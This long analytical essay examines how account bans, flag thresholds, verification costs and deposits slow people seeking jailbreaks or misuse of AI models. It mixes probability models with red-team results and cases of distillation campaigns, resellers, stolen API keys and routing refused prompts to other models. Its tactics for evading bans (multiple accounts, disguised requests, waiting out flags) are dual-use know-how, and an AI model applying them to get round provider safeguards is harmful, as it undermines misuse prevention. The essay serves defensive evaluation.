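In its safeguards report, Anthropic similarly assumes that someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. But it acknowledges that a non-expert might get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without further help, and it isn't confident about how likely this is. It left such cases out of its main analysis, though it believes its safeguards reduce the risk from them too.

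The difference matters because Anthropic expects effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. If the attacker in the invented example can use only five answers a day, and only on one day in five, the project takes about 100 days instead of 20. But an attacker who can save up questions, ask 50 at once and use the answers later needs only two of those days, which might both come within ten days. The uplift model excludes this possibility by assuming that attackers want a fixed number of answers each day and gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting that number at an upper limit, but the limit would have to be very high for an attacker who can collect answers in advance.

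AI agents make the number of requests even harder to define. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Two models released in April 2026 completed the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A person could start such a run with one instruction, so counting their requests per day would reveal very little about the attack's progress. The agent still produces many messages that classifiers can flag and block, but a ban that follows two days of human review may come after the attack is over. For this kind of misuse, the attacker still loses time to finding the jailbreak and to any bans during that search, but later bans may add no delay.

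### Numbers or obstacles?

Since the paper came out in May 2025, no AI developer appears to have published a safety case that uses the uplift model. Three of the paper's authors work at the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible approaches.

Anthropic chose a different approach in the same month. It wrote that confidently quantifying the risk of catastrophic harm was not yet feasible, and set a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that developers who make every assumption conservative may raise false alarms and burden themselves unnecessarily.

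Both positions are reasonable because they concern different parts of the calculation. A developer can measure evasion time, with and without the time added for bans, in a few months of testing. Converting evasion time into yearly damage requires estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist, and there are few catastrophic attacks to learn from. Developers could publish the evasion times even if they don't trust the damage estimates, and readers could apply their own assumptions about persistence.

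Experts have estimated some of the other inputs. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Assuming exactly 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. These figures are totals, so to estimate how much a ban would reduce them, a developer also needs to know how long the attackers would persist.

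Anterola and colleagues avoid the question of persistence by giving each way of releasing a model a single multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for public API access, lower for more restricted access, and sometimes higher for downloadable weights. Multiplying the harm expected under public access by this number gives the harm expected under another kind of release. This is easier to use than a time-cost curve, but the values are the paper's own illustrative guesses.

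The uplift model also produces a ratio, which could help replace such guesses. In the invented example, the safeguards reduce the added damage to 38% of the unprotected level when attackers replace accounts slowly, and to 79% when they replace them quickly. These ratios use an unprotected model as the baseline, not public access, so they can't be used directly in the other scale. But both methods need evidence about how easily attackers get around account checks. Anterola and colleagues call for audits of how often identity checks accept people they should reject, and how often attackers take over other people's accounts. With that information, a provider could replace the six hours or 30 minutes assumed in the example with a measured figure.

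## What are the odds of success before an account is banned?

The delay from bans depends on how many bans an attacker gets and how long each one takes to get around. A log of would-be bans shows how many one tester would have received under one ban rule. A provider can estimate the number for other attackers and rules with a simple probability model based on how often attempts succeed, how often safeguards flag them, and how many flags trigger a ban.

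### A race against the fifth flag

Suppose each attempt has probability s of succeeding without being flagged and probability f of being flagged by safeguards. The remaining attempts neither succeed nor get flagged, as when the AI declines and no monitor reacts. The provider bans the account at the m-th flag.

Attempts that bring neither a success nor a flag use up time but leave the account as it was, so the calculation can skip them. Among the remaining attempts, the share that are flags is f/(s + f). The account closes without a success only if the first m of these are all flags, so the chance of success before closure is:

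P = 1 − (f/(s + f))^m

An attacker who keeps opening accounts until one succeeds needs 1/P of them on average.

In an invented example, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (s) and a 20% chance of being flagged (f), and the provider closes an account at the fifth flag. The chance that a flag comes before a success is f/(s + f), which is 0.2/0.205, or 0.9756. The chance that the account is closed before any attempt succeeds is the fifth power of that, or 0.884.

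| Attacker or tester | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt tester with 1,000 attempts | 1 − 0.995^1000 | 99% |
| One ordinary account | 1 − 0.9756^5 | 12% |
| Twenty ordinary accounts | 1 − 0.884^20 | 92% |

With an 11.6% chance of success per account, an attacker needs an average of 8.6 accounts (1/0.116) to succeed. The exempt tester's 99% is therefore a reasonable forecast for an attacker with twenty accounts, but it is far too high for someone with only one.

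An attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, or 200, with or without bans. With bans, the attacker loses an account about every 23 attempts. The attacker collects 40 flags on average along the way.

When successes are much rarer than flags, P is close to m × s/f, so halving the success rate protects the service about as much as doubling the flag rate. The provider can estimate s/f by dividing successes by flags in an exempt team's log, then try different values of m without repeating the test.

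A lower m stops more attackers but also bans more innocent people. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. The table shows the trade-off if an ordinary user sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of being flagged.

| Flags that close an account | Accounts an attacker needs | Ordinary users who lose theirs |
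|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 39% |
| 2 | 21 | 9% |
| 5 | 8.6 | About 1 in 5,800 |
| 10 | 4.6 | Practically none |

The last column is too optimistic for some users, because false alarms probably fall mostly on people such as biologists, who could reach five flags while most customers never get one. A provider that has staff review accounts before closing them can set a lower threshold.

### Turning attempts into days

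If each account can make only ten attempts a day, an attacker using one account at a time needs 20 days for the average search of 200 attempts, plus the time to replace about eight accounts. The attacker has a 30% chance of success within a week and a 78% chance within 30 days. The exempt tester's 1,000 attempts would take 100 days at the same rate, so an exemption from request limits can matter as much as an exemption from bans.

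An attacker can get around a per-account limit by using several accounts at once. Five accounts would reduce the 20 days to four, with about the same number of bans. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper on attackers who copy an AI model by training another on its answers, treats an attacker's query budget as the result of constraints such as money, usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring for coordinated activity, and of the attacker's ability to get around them. A request limit is therefore much stronger if the provider can tell that the five accounts belong to one person.

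A limit of ten attempts a day would be too low for most paying customers, and real limits can be far looser. In 2019, Google let each user of its image-recognition service send 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the 200 attempts would take about seven seconds.

### Using measured success rates

When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of red-team prompts against their original pair of classifiers, 0.5% succeeded, the same as the invented rate in the example. With only the classifier that screens incoming messages, 2% did. At 2%, one account in the example would have a 38% chance of success before a ban, and an attacker would need 2.6 accounts on average.

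Success in that test meant getting a harmful answer to one prompt. The rate is far lower if success means finding a jailbreak that works on most of a list of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found one such attack against the newest system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of classifiers.

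At the newest system's rate of one success in 198,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 7,900 accounts, assuming the same invented flag rate and ban rule. For the previous generation, an attacker would need about 2,100. The estimate for the newest system is very uncertain because it is based on a single success, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,400 to 310,000 accounts.

The average across all testers can also be misleading because it includes the failures of everyone who found nothing. The person who found the vulnerability took 30 hours. At the testers' average pace of 114 attempts an hour, that is about 3,400 attempts, which would bring about 680 flags and get 137 accounts banned. That is still many accounts, but it is about one-sixtieth of the estimate based on all testers. A skilled attacker's results may be closer to the successful tester's than to the average.

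Success rates also vary between requests. Suppose that attempts succeed 1% of the time for half of the requests on a list and never for the other half. The average is still 0.5%, and one ordinary account still has about an 11% chance of success on a randomly chosen request. But the exempt tester with 1,000 attempts per request now gets answers to only 50% of the requests, not 99%. Using a single average therefore overstates the success of many attempts but has little effect on the estimate for one account.

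Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula that allows for this variation. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, the share after a larger number N is roughly:

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the results of the first n attempts on each request, and is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000. If every request were equally easy, the prediction would be 99%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also attributes the slow rise to tasks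 with a tiny chance of success on any one attempt.

Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can keep trying, and warn that tests with few attempts underestimate the risk. But for an attacker with one account that closes after about 23 attempts, the early part of the curve is what matters.

### Counting flags in older research

Before chatbots were common, researchers studying image classifiers, such as the filters social networks use to remove nudity, began measuring attacks by the number of accounts and flags involved. An attacker may submit thousands of slightly altered copies of an image to get one past a filter, and for years researchers measured the effort this took by the total number of queries.

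In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) measured how many accounts an attacker would need to succeed. Their defence kept a history of each user's queries and closed the account when a new query was too similar to earlier ones. The attacker lost an account with each detection, so the number of detections before a success was roughly the number of accounts needed. Two standard attacks triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. The most effective attack the researchers designed to evade the defence still triggered 97.

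Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker could wait for the history to clear before each query that would trigger a detection. Doing this 97 times would take more than a year. If the provider kept each user's last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with harmless queries, but at Google's prices the attack would cost about $1,500 instead of $20.

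Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put the cost of flags into a formula:

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here c_0 is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged query, which can lead to a suspension or ban. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

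Attackers can therefore save money by sending more queries if fewer of them are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compared two attacks on a commercial nudity filter. One used 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172, while the other used 311, of which it flagged 79. If an account is lost after seven flags, the first attack needs about 25 accounts and the second about 12. The seven-flag limit is based on Meta's policy, under which the seventh violation brought only a one-day restriction on posting. An attacker could have waited a day and kept the account, so the true number of accounts needed might be lower.

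In the flag-and-ban example, the average search costs 200 × c_0 + 40 × c_flagged. Because five flags close an account, each flag costs about a fifth as much as a new account. The queries themselves can be cheap. In UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), one automated attack, run from accounts exempt from bans, used about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330.

### Accounts with a shared history

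The 92% figure for twenty accounts assumes that the provider never connects them. Suppose instead that the attacker has all twenty from the start, and that each ban has some chance of leading the provider to find and close the rest.

| Chance that a ban exposes the other accounts | Chance of success with twenty accounts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 12% |

Even a modest ability to link an attacker's accounts removes most of the benefit of having many. But an attacker who can get new accounts unconnected to the old ones can start again.

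Providers do close accounts in groups. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned for covert political campaigns. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy its technology. These campaigns needed a lot of output, which gave OpenAI plenty of evidence to link the accounts. Someone searching for a jailbreak with nine accounts leaves much less evidence. The second case also shows that a determined group can obtain thousands of accounts.

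The content of the requests can also reveal a connection. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) identifies repeated near-copies of refused requests as a strong sign that someone is searching for a jailbreak. If the provider watches for this, f rises as the search continues, and the fifth flag comes sooner than the formula predicts.

Some newer defences judge a user's whole record. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested one that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages and asks a language model to assess them together. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, one model scored 0.86 at identifying harmful users this way, compared with 0.71 at identifying harmful messages one at a time. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious messages works better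 than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can send harmless messages to push harmful ones out of the recent record. Harmless requests still increased the new defence's false alarms, and it could only track users who kept the same account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and uses a language model to examine any group that looks suspicious. The researchers built it to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts, but in a two-month exercise it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. Six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names, and those who searched for jailbreaks kept reusing variations of the same ones. The monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up in other sessions, so a new user name did not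 completely separate attackers from their earlier activity.

If this raised the flag rate in the invented example from 20% to 40%, one account's chance of success would fall from 12% to 6%, and the expected number of accounts needed for one success would almost double, to 17.

Cross-account monitoring raises many false alarms. In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that looked at each conversation separately. Both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a large service. A provider could send these cases for review instead of blocking them. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of attacks, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found the cross-account monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

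Any such monitor has limits. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a harmful task into permissible requests and send them from accounts that the provider cannot connect. They proved that the provider's records can look the same whether one person is combining the answers or several unrelated people are using them separately. None of the ten defences they tested could stop these attacks while keeping false alarms within set limits. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones. A jailbreak search is easier to notice because many of its requests are openly harmful, so the result applies mainly to attackers who have found a way to avoid flags.

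Attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula ignores. If an attacker learns enough from each closed account to raise s by half for the next one, the expected number of accounts falls from 8.6 to 3.9. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request, and adjusted accordingly, succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

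An attacker who keeps refining one idea across accounts improves faster than one who starts afresh with each account, but their accounts are also easier to link.

### Slow bans and patient attackers

The calculation so far applies to an account that closes immediately at the fifth flag. If a person has to review the account first, the attacker can make d more attempts during the review, and the attacker's chance of failure becomes (f/(s + f))^m × (1 − s)^d.

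Suppose the review takes two days. At ten attempts a day, the attacker gets 20 more attempts, and the chance of success on one account rises from 12% to 20%. But if the provider sets no request limit and a program makes 1,000 attempts in that time, the chance is 99%, the same as for the exempt tester. A slow review is tolerable only if something else restricts the attacker in the meantime, such as a request limit that drops automatically at the third flag.

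A short delay before closing an account can also help the provider. If the account closes immediately after the query that triggers the ban, the attacker learns which query it was. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries, or closing accounts only at preset points. One version of the second method would give the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, reducing the number of accounts needed from 97 to about 88.

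Attackers can also lower their risk of a ban by accepting a slower search. If disguising each request reduces the flag rate from 20% to 5% but also halves the success rate, to 0.25%, one account has a 22% chance of success before it is banned, and the attacker needs an average of 4.6 accounts instead of 8.6. The average search then takes 400 attempts, or 40 days at ten a day. This suits an attacker with few accounts and plenty of time, but one who can easily get more accounts would do better without disguising requests.

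Old flags may also expire. If the provider counts only flags from the past 30 days, an attacker who stops after the fourth and waits for them to expire could keep one account indefinitely. Collecting 40 flags at this pace would take about ten months. The provider could prevent this by never deleting flags, but long-standing customers would then accumulate false alarms until they lost their accounts.

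### Finding a jailbreak and using one

All of these figures are for someone still searching for a jailbreak. The odds are very different for someone who already has one, because s and f take different values in the same formula.

Suppose a finished jailbreak works on half of all attempts and draws a flag on 1% of them. The attacker from the earlier example, who needs 100 answers, will make about 200 requests and collect two flags on average. With a single ordinary account, this attacker has a 95% chance of getting all 100 answers before the fifth flag triggers a ban. Under the same ban rule, the person searching for the jailbreak had a 12% chance of finding it.

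| | Searching for a jailbreak | Using a finished one |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5% | 50% |
| Flag rate per attempt | 20% | 1% |
| Goal | One success | 100 answers |
| Average number of requests | 200 | 200 |
| Average number of flags | 40 | 2 |
| Chance of finishing on one account | 12% | 95% |

With a limit of ten requests a day, both people need about 20 days. For the person with the finished jailbreak, that makes the limit a much bigger obstacle than the ban rule.

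These results depend on the jailbreak rarely being flagged. If 10% of attempts were flagged, getting the 100 answers would produce about 20 flags, and the attacker would need four or five accounts. A provider that has an exempt team's jailbreak can measure its flag rate directly by using it for a long series of requests and counting those flags separately from the ones in the team's search, since a single total would hide the difference between the two.

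Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their defence for image classifiers. It could not detect an attack prepared on another system, because the attack arrived without any suspicious history. They recommended combining the defence with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to find and patch the jailbreak itself.

Sharing a jailbreak widely can make it easier for the provider to detect. If fifty strangers use the same wording, each may draw only two flags, but the provider has a hundred similar flagged requests to compare. A monitor that groups requests across accounts might detect the pattern even if no single account is close to a ban. The provider could then block the wording for everyone. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private avoids this risk but has to find one first.

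## How much do bans and account checks slow real attackers?

The estimates above used invented values for how quickly a provider closes an attacker's account and how easily the attacker replaces it. AI providers publish very little about how quickly they close accounts. There is more evidence about replacement, because sellers openly advertise help with opening fake accounts and Anthropic has described what several attackers did after it banned them.

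### How OpenAI acts against an account

When a GPT-6 Astra user's account crosses one of OpenAI's risk thresholds for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the automated or human review described earlier considers the account's behaviour as a whole. Much work in these fields is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. OpenAI may act against the account if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together or repeated requests for practical biological help that its policies forbid.

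OpenAI can then respond in several ways, depending on the product and the circumstances:

- monitor the account more closely
- block a wider range of its requests
- ask the user to apply for a trusted access programme
- restrict the account's access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities
- suspend or ban the account

Providers can also respond to flags without closing the account, for example by tightening their blocking, and a log of would-be bans misses the effect of these responses. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 12% chance of success on one account before the fifth flag closed it. If the provider tightened its blocking after the second flag, and this halved the attacker's success rate from then on, the chance would fall to about 8% under the same ban rule. The attacker could escape the tighter blocking by opening a new account, unless the provider linked the two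 accounts.

OpenAI can act against a single end user of a business's app if the business sends an identifier for each user, but sending these identifiers is optional. If a reseller leaves them out, OpenAI may have to either ban everyone who uses the account or ban no one.

OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and says its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It directs people who do this work to its trusted access programmes, which makes their accounts worth stealing. In one evaluation of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders. Individuals must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, but a thief who got past that security would gain far more than one who only replaced a banned account.

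OpenAI evaluates the monitors that screen messages, but its description of account enforcement doesn't give the thresholds, the share of malicious accounts caught or the typical time from first flag to ban. It keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the thresholds, but the typical time to a ban would help attackers much less, so the case for withholding it is weaker.

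### The price of another account

Many online services text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Over the past decade, a market has grown for receiving these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and others, describes an index of daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

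| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Roozenbeek described the costs as "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. If a buyer also has to pay for failed attempts, the average US price is about $1.24 per verified account with the first seller and $0.29 with the second.

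The researchers attribute the high prices of verification in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules, so identity rules seem to make fake accounts more expensive. But if a service accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker can buy verification in a cheaper one.

The university's announcement gives no price for an AI service, and some AI services have no phone check. According to OpenAI's help page *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT users no longer have to verify a phone number. OpenAI does require verification before a customer creates their first API key.

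In the earlier invented example, the average search for a jailbreak used up 8.6 accounts. Verifying that many by phone would cost about $2 at the US price. Under the same assumptions, the most successful tester of Anthropic's newest classifiers would have needed about 137 accounts, which would cost about $36 to verify. These totals leave out subscriptions, payment cards and the attacker's time, which probably cost much more.

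### Thousands of accounts at once

The best-documented users of fake AI accounts are companies that want to copy a model by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation is legitimate when the original model's owner agrees to it, but Anthropic does not allow rivals to distill Claude. It also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Verifying that many accounts by phone would cost about $6,200 at the average US price. The companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account belonging to one of these services, a new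 one replaced it.

Anthropic has since described further campaigns, including one it attributes to the technology company Alibaba. Tom's Hardware covered that campaign in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The other later figures in the table come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
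|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, announced in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, a separate ten-day period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

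An account in the invented jailbreak search lasted for about 23 attempts, while most of these accounts sent hundreds of requests or more. They probably lasted longer mainly because a single request for help with coding or data analysis looks innocent. Anthropic identified the campaigns by their volume, repetition and coordination across accounts. The averages are therefore little help in estimating how long an account would last if its owner kept asking for help with a weapon. The campaigns do show that an organisation with money can get far more accounts than the invented example requires.

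Banning a whole pool of accounts does not necessarily end a campaign either. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that three US security agencies allege six Chinese companies have extracted answers from American models since at least late 2024. If the allegation is true, nearly two years of countermeasures have not stopped the companies.

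Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

### Access without an account

Some attackers never open an account with the AI provider. They buy access from a reseller or steal it from a customer.

Resellers of Claude access are easy to find in China. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell it, an occupant told The Information (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Resellers deal with sign-up checks and bans, so their customers may never learn that an account has been closed.

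A reseller also mixes its customers' histories. Anthropic investigated one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used the account to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the work, which concerned weakening a virus and was dual-use. Even if they had flagged it, the flags would have gone on the record of an account that the customer could abandon without penalty. An attacker may also lose access because of another customer's flags, but another reseller may be easy to find.

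Stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a customer's account, are even more useful to attackers. The customer pays for the attack, and the activity looks like the customer's own. In spring 2026, a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

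Banning the account is an awkward response to a stolen key because the account belongs to the victim. The provider or the customer has to notice the theft and cancel the key. The attacker then needs another key, and flags on the old account no longer matter. The flag-and-ban model can still describe these attackers if *m* is the number of flags that leads someone to cancel the key, but nobody has published that number.

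### How long attackers had before a ban

The September report often describes how long an attacker was active and what they achieved, but it does not give the time to ban for each case.

| Attacker | Known period of activity | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Political hacker | A month | Access to at least 14 organisations |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, on one stolen key | About three weeks | Further intrusions |
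| Researcher working on bird flu | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Help with planning, data analysis and writing, from weaker models |
| Reseller with an orthopoxvirus customer | Days | A complete grant application |
| Operator of fake dating apps | At least two weeks | About 2.36 million messages, sent to at least 25,000 people |

These periods are much longer than an afternoon of jailbreaking. Several of the attackers had time to finish substantial work, which a ban can't undo. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude and had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

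The clearest evidence on what happens after a ban comes from a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated, banned all the associated accounts, and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

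A coordinated takedown therefore delayed this operator by days, whereas replacing one account from a ready pool may take minutes. The time-cost method can use both figures. In the invented twenty-day project, two takedowns causing three-day delays would raise the total time from 25 days without bans to 31 and reduce the share of attackers who finish from 43% to 36%. The share fell much further, to 21%, when an attacker needed six hours to replace each of 30 accounts.

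The operator also changed the service to send biology prompts that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. In its code, the operator described this as a way to avoid excessive refusals. The change also kept the most suspicious prompts from reaching Anthropic, where they could have led to another ban. Anthropic's safeguards had moved these requests to other models but had not prevented the research, and Claude continued to help edit the results.

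### The attackers missing from the reports

All of these cases involve attackers Anthropic detected, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. This selection biases the evidence in both directions.

Threat reports leave out attackers whom nobody detects, which makes enforcement look better than it is. The missing cases would include anyone who drew no flags for a year, which would be the strongest evidence against relying on bans. Even the detected campaigns may be larger than they first appear. Anthropic initially counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, but later counted over 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap, so either the campaign grew very quickly or the first count missed much of it.

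Attackers who gave up are also missing from threat reports, which makes enforcement look less effective than it is. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a service, which never notices 20 of them and bans the other 80. Of those 80, 70 stop after their first ban and 10 return with new accounts. A threat report would probably feature some of the 10, because people who stop after a ban make less interesting case studies. A reader might then conclude that bans never work, even though they stopped 70 of the 80 people banned in this example.

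A better approach is to search all the activity from a fixed period. Anthropic did this for 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The provider still has to recognise who is behind an account, but cases aren't selected because they make a good story. If Anthropic banned the groups behind these efforts, followed them for six months, and published how many returned and how soon, readers would have a direct estimate of how well bans work.

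### Deposits, identity checks and friction

Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI and co-author of the article on jailbreak disclosure, thinks bans are weak for now because resellers make them cheap to get around. Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Anthropic has stopped people in China from creating accounts, but "everyone I know in China has a Claude account." Gleave would prefer a minimum deposit to identity checks because a deposit would make accounts expensive to replace without requiring customers to prove who they are.

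The effect of a deposit depends on its size and on what happens to the money after a ban. Suppose every new account needs $50 of prepaid credit, and the provider keeps whatever is left when it bans the account. An attacker whose accounts are banned after a few cheap requests would lose nearly $50 on each.

| Accounts lost in the search | Phone verification at $0.26 each | Deposits at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
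| 8.6 | $2 | $430 |
| 137 | $36 | $6,850 |

The larger sum is almost a quarter of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice attacker. Honest customers would lose nothing, because they would spend the credit on ordinary use, but having to pay $50 in advance could still deter students and people in poorer countries.

Deposits would do much less against distillation. A company that sends a thousand long requests from each account may spend most of the credit before the ban, so it loses little. A deposit also wouldn't deter someone who pays with a stolen card or uses a stolen key. The proxy services in Anthropic's cases used both. Deposits would work best against attackers who pay with their own money and get caught early.

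Identity checks have a different weakness, which is that they apply to the account holder, who may be a reseller or someone whose identity was stolen. Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the inconvenience. In a fraud operation against other online services, one criminal group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and took over their verified sessions. Still, stolen identities are harder to get than phone codes, and a check, unlike a deposit, gives the provider a way to recognise someone who returns.

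OpenAI makes a more modest argument for bans than Gleave's criticism might suggest. It describes bans as one source of friction alongside refusals and blocks, and doesn't claim that a ban will keep a determined person out for good. Even small delays can add up if someone developing a biological weapon needs help fifty times.

The Anthropic cases support part of this. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which fits the idea that serious biological work takes sustained help. But the main obstacle was Anthropic's classifiers, which confined the researcher to its weakest models. Similarly, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities after its safeguards degraded the attempts, and moved to targets that it thought had weaker safeguards. In both cases, the visible obstacles were blocks, and the attackers adapted by switching models.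 Bans may have discouraged other people who don't appear in the report, but there is no published count of them.

Gleave is probably right about attackers who know where to buy access. OpenAI's argument is stronger for those who don't, or who fear a reseller might cheat them. That fear is reasonable, because one group that advertised cheap access to Claude was serving a different model and stealing its customers' login details.

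### Which attackers, and which harms?

How far to lower an exempt red team's success rate when estimating a real attacker's depends on who the attacker is, whether they already have a jailbreak, and how much help they need. Nobody has measured these effects directly, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and calculations above.

| Attacker | Reduction if one answer is enough | Reduction if the project needs months of help |
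|---|---|---|
| Lone novice searching for a jailbreak on their own accounts | Large | Very large |
| Lone novice with a working jailbreak from someone else | Almost none | Small to moderate |
| Organised group with resellers or stolen keys | Almost none | Small to moderate |
| State or large company | Almost none | Small |

A lone novice who starts from scratch will probably draw many flags, as UK AISI's experts did, and these lead to a ban. Someone with a single account in their own name who is afraid to open another could plausibly see a reduction as large as the one in the invented example, from 99% for the exempt tester to 12% for one ordinary account. This holds even if they need only one answer, because the ban would come first. If they need months of help, they also have to keep the account, or keep replacing it, while the provider looks for their jailbreak and patches it.

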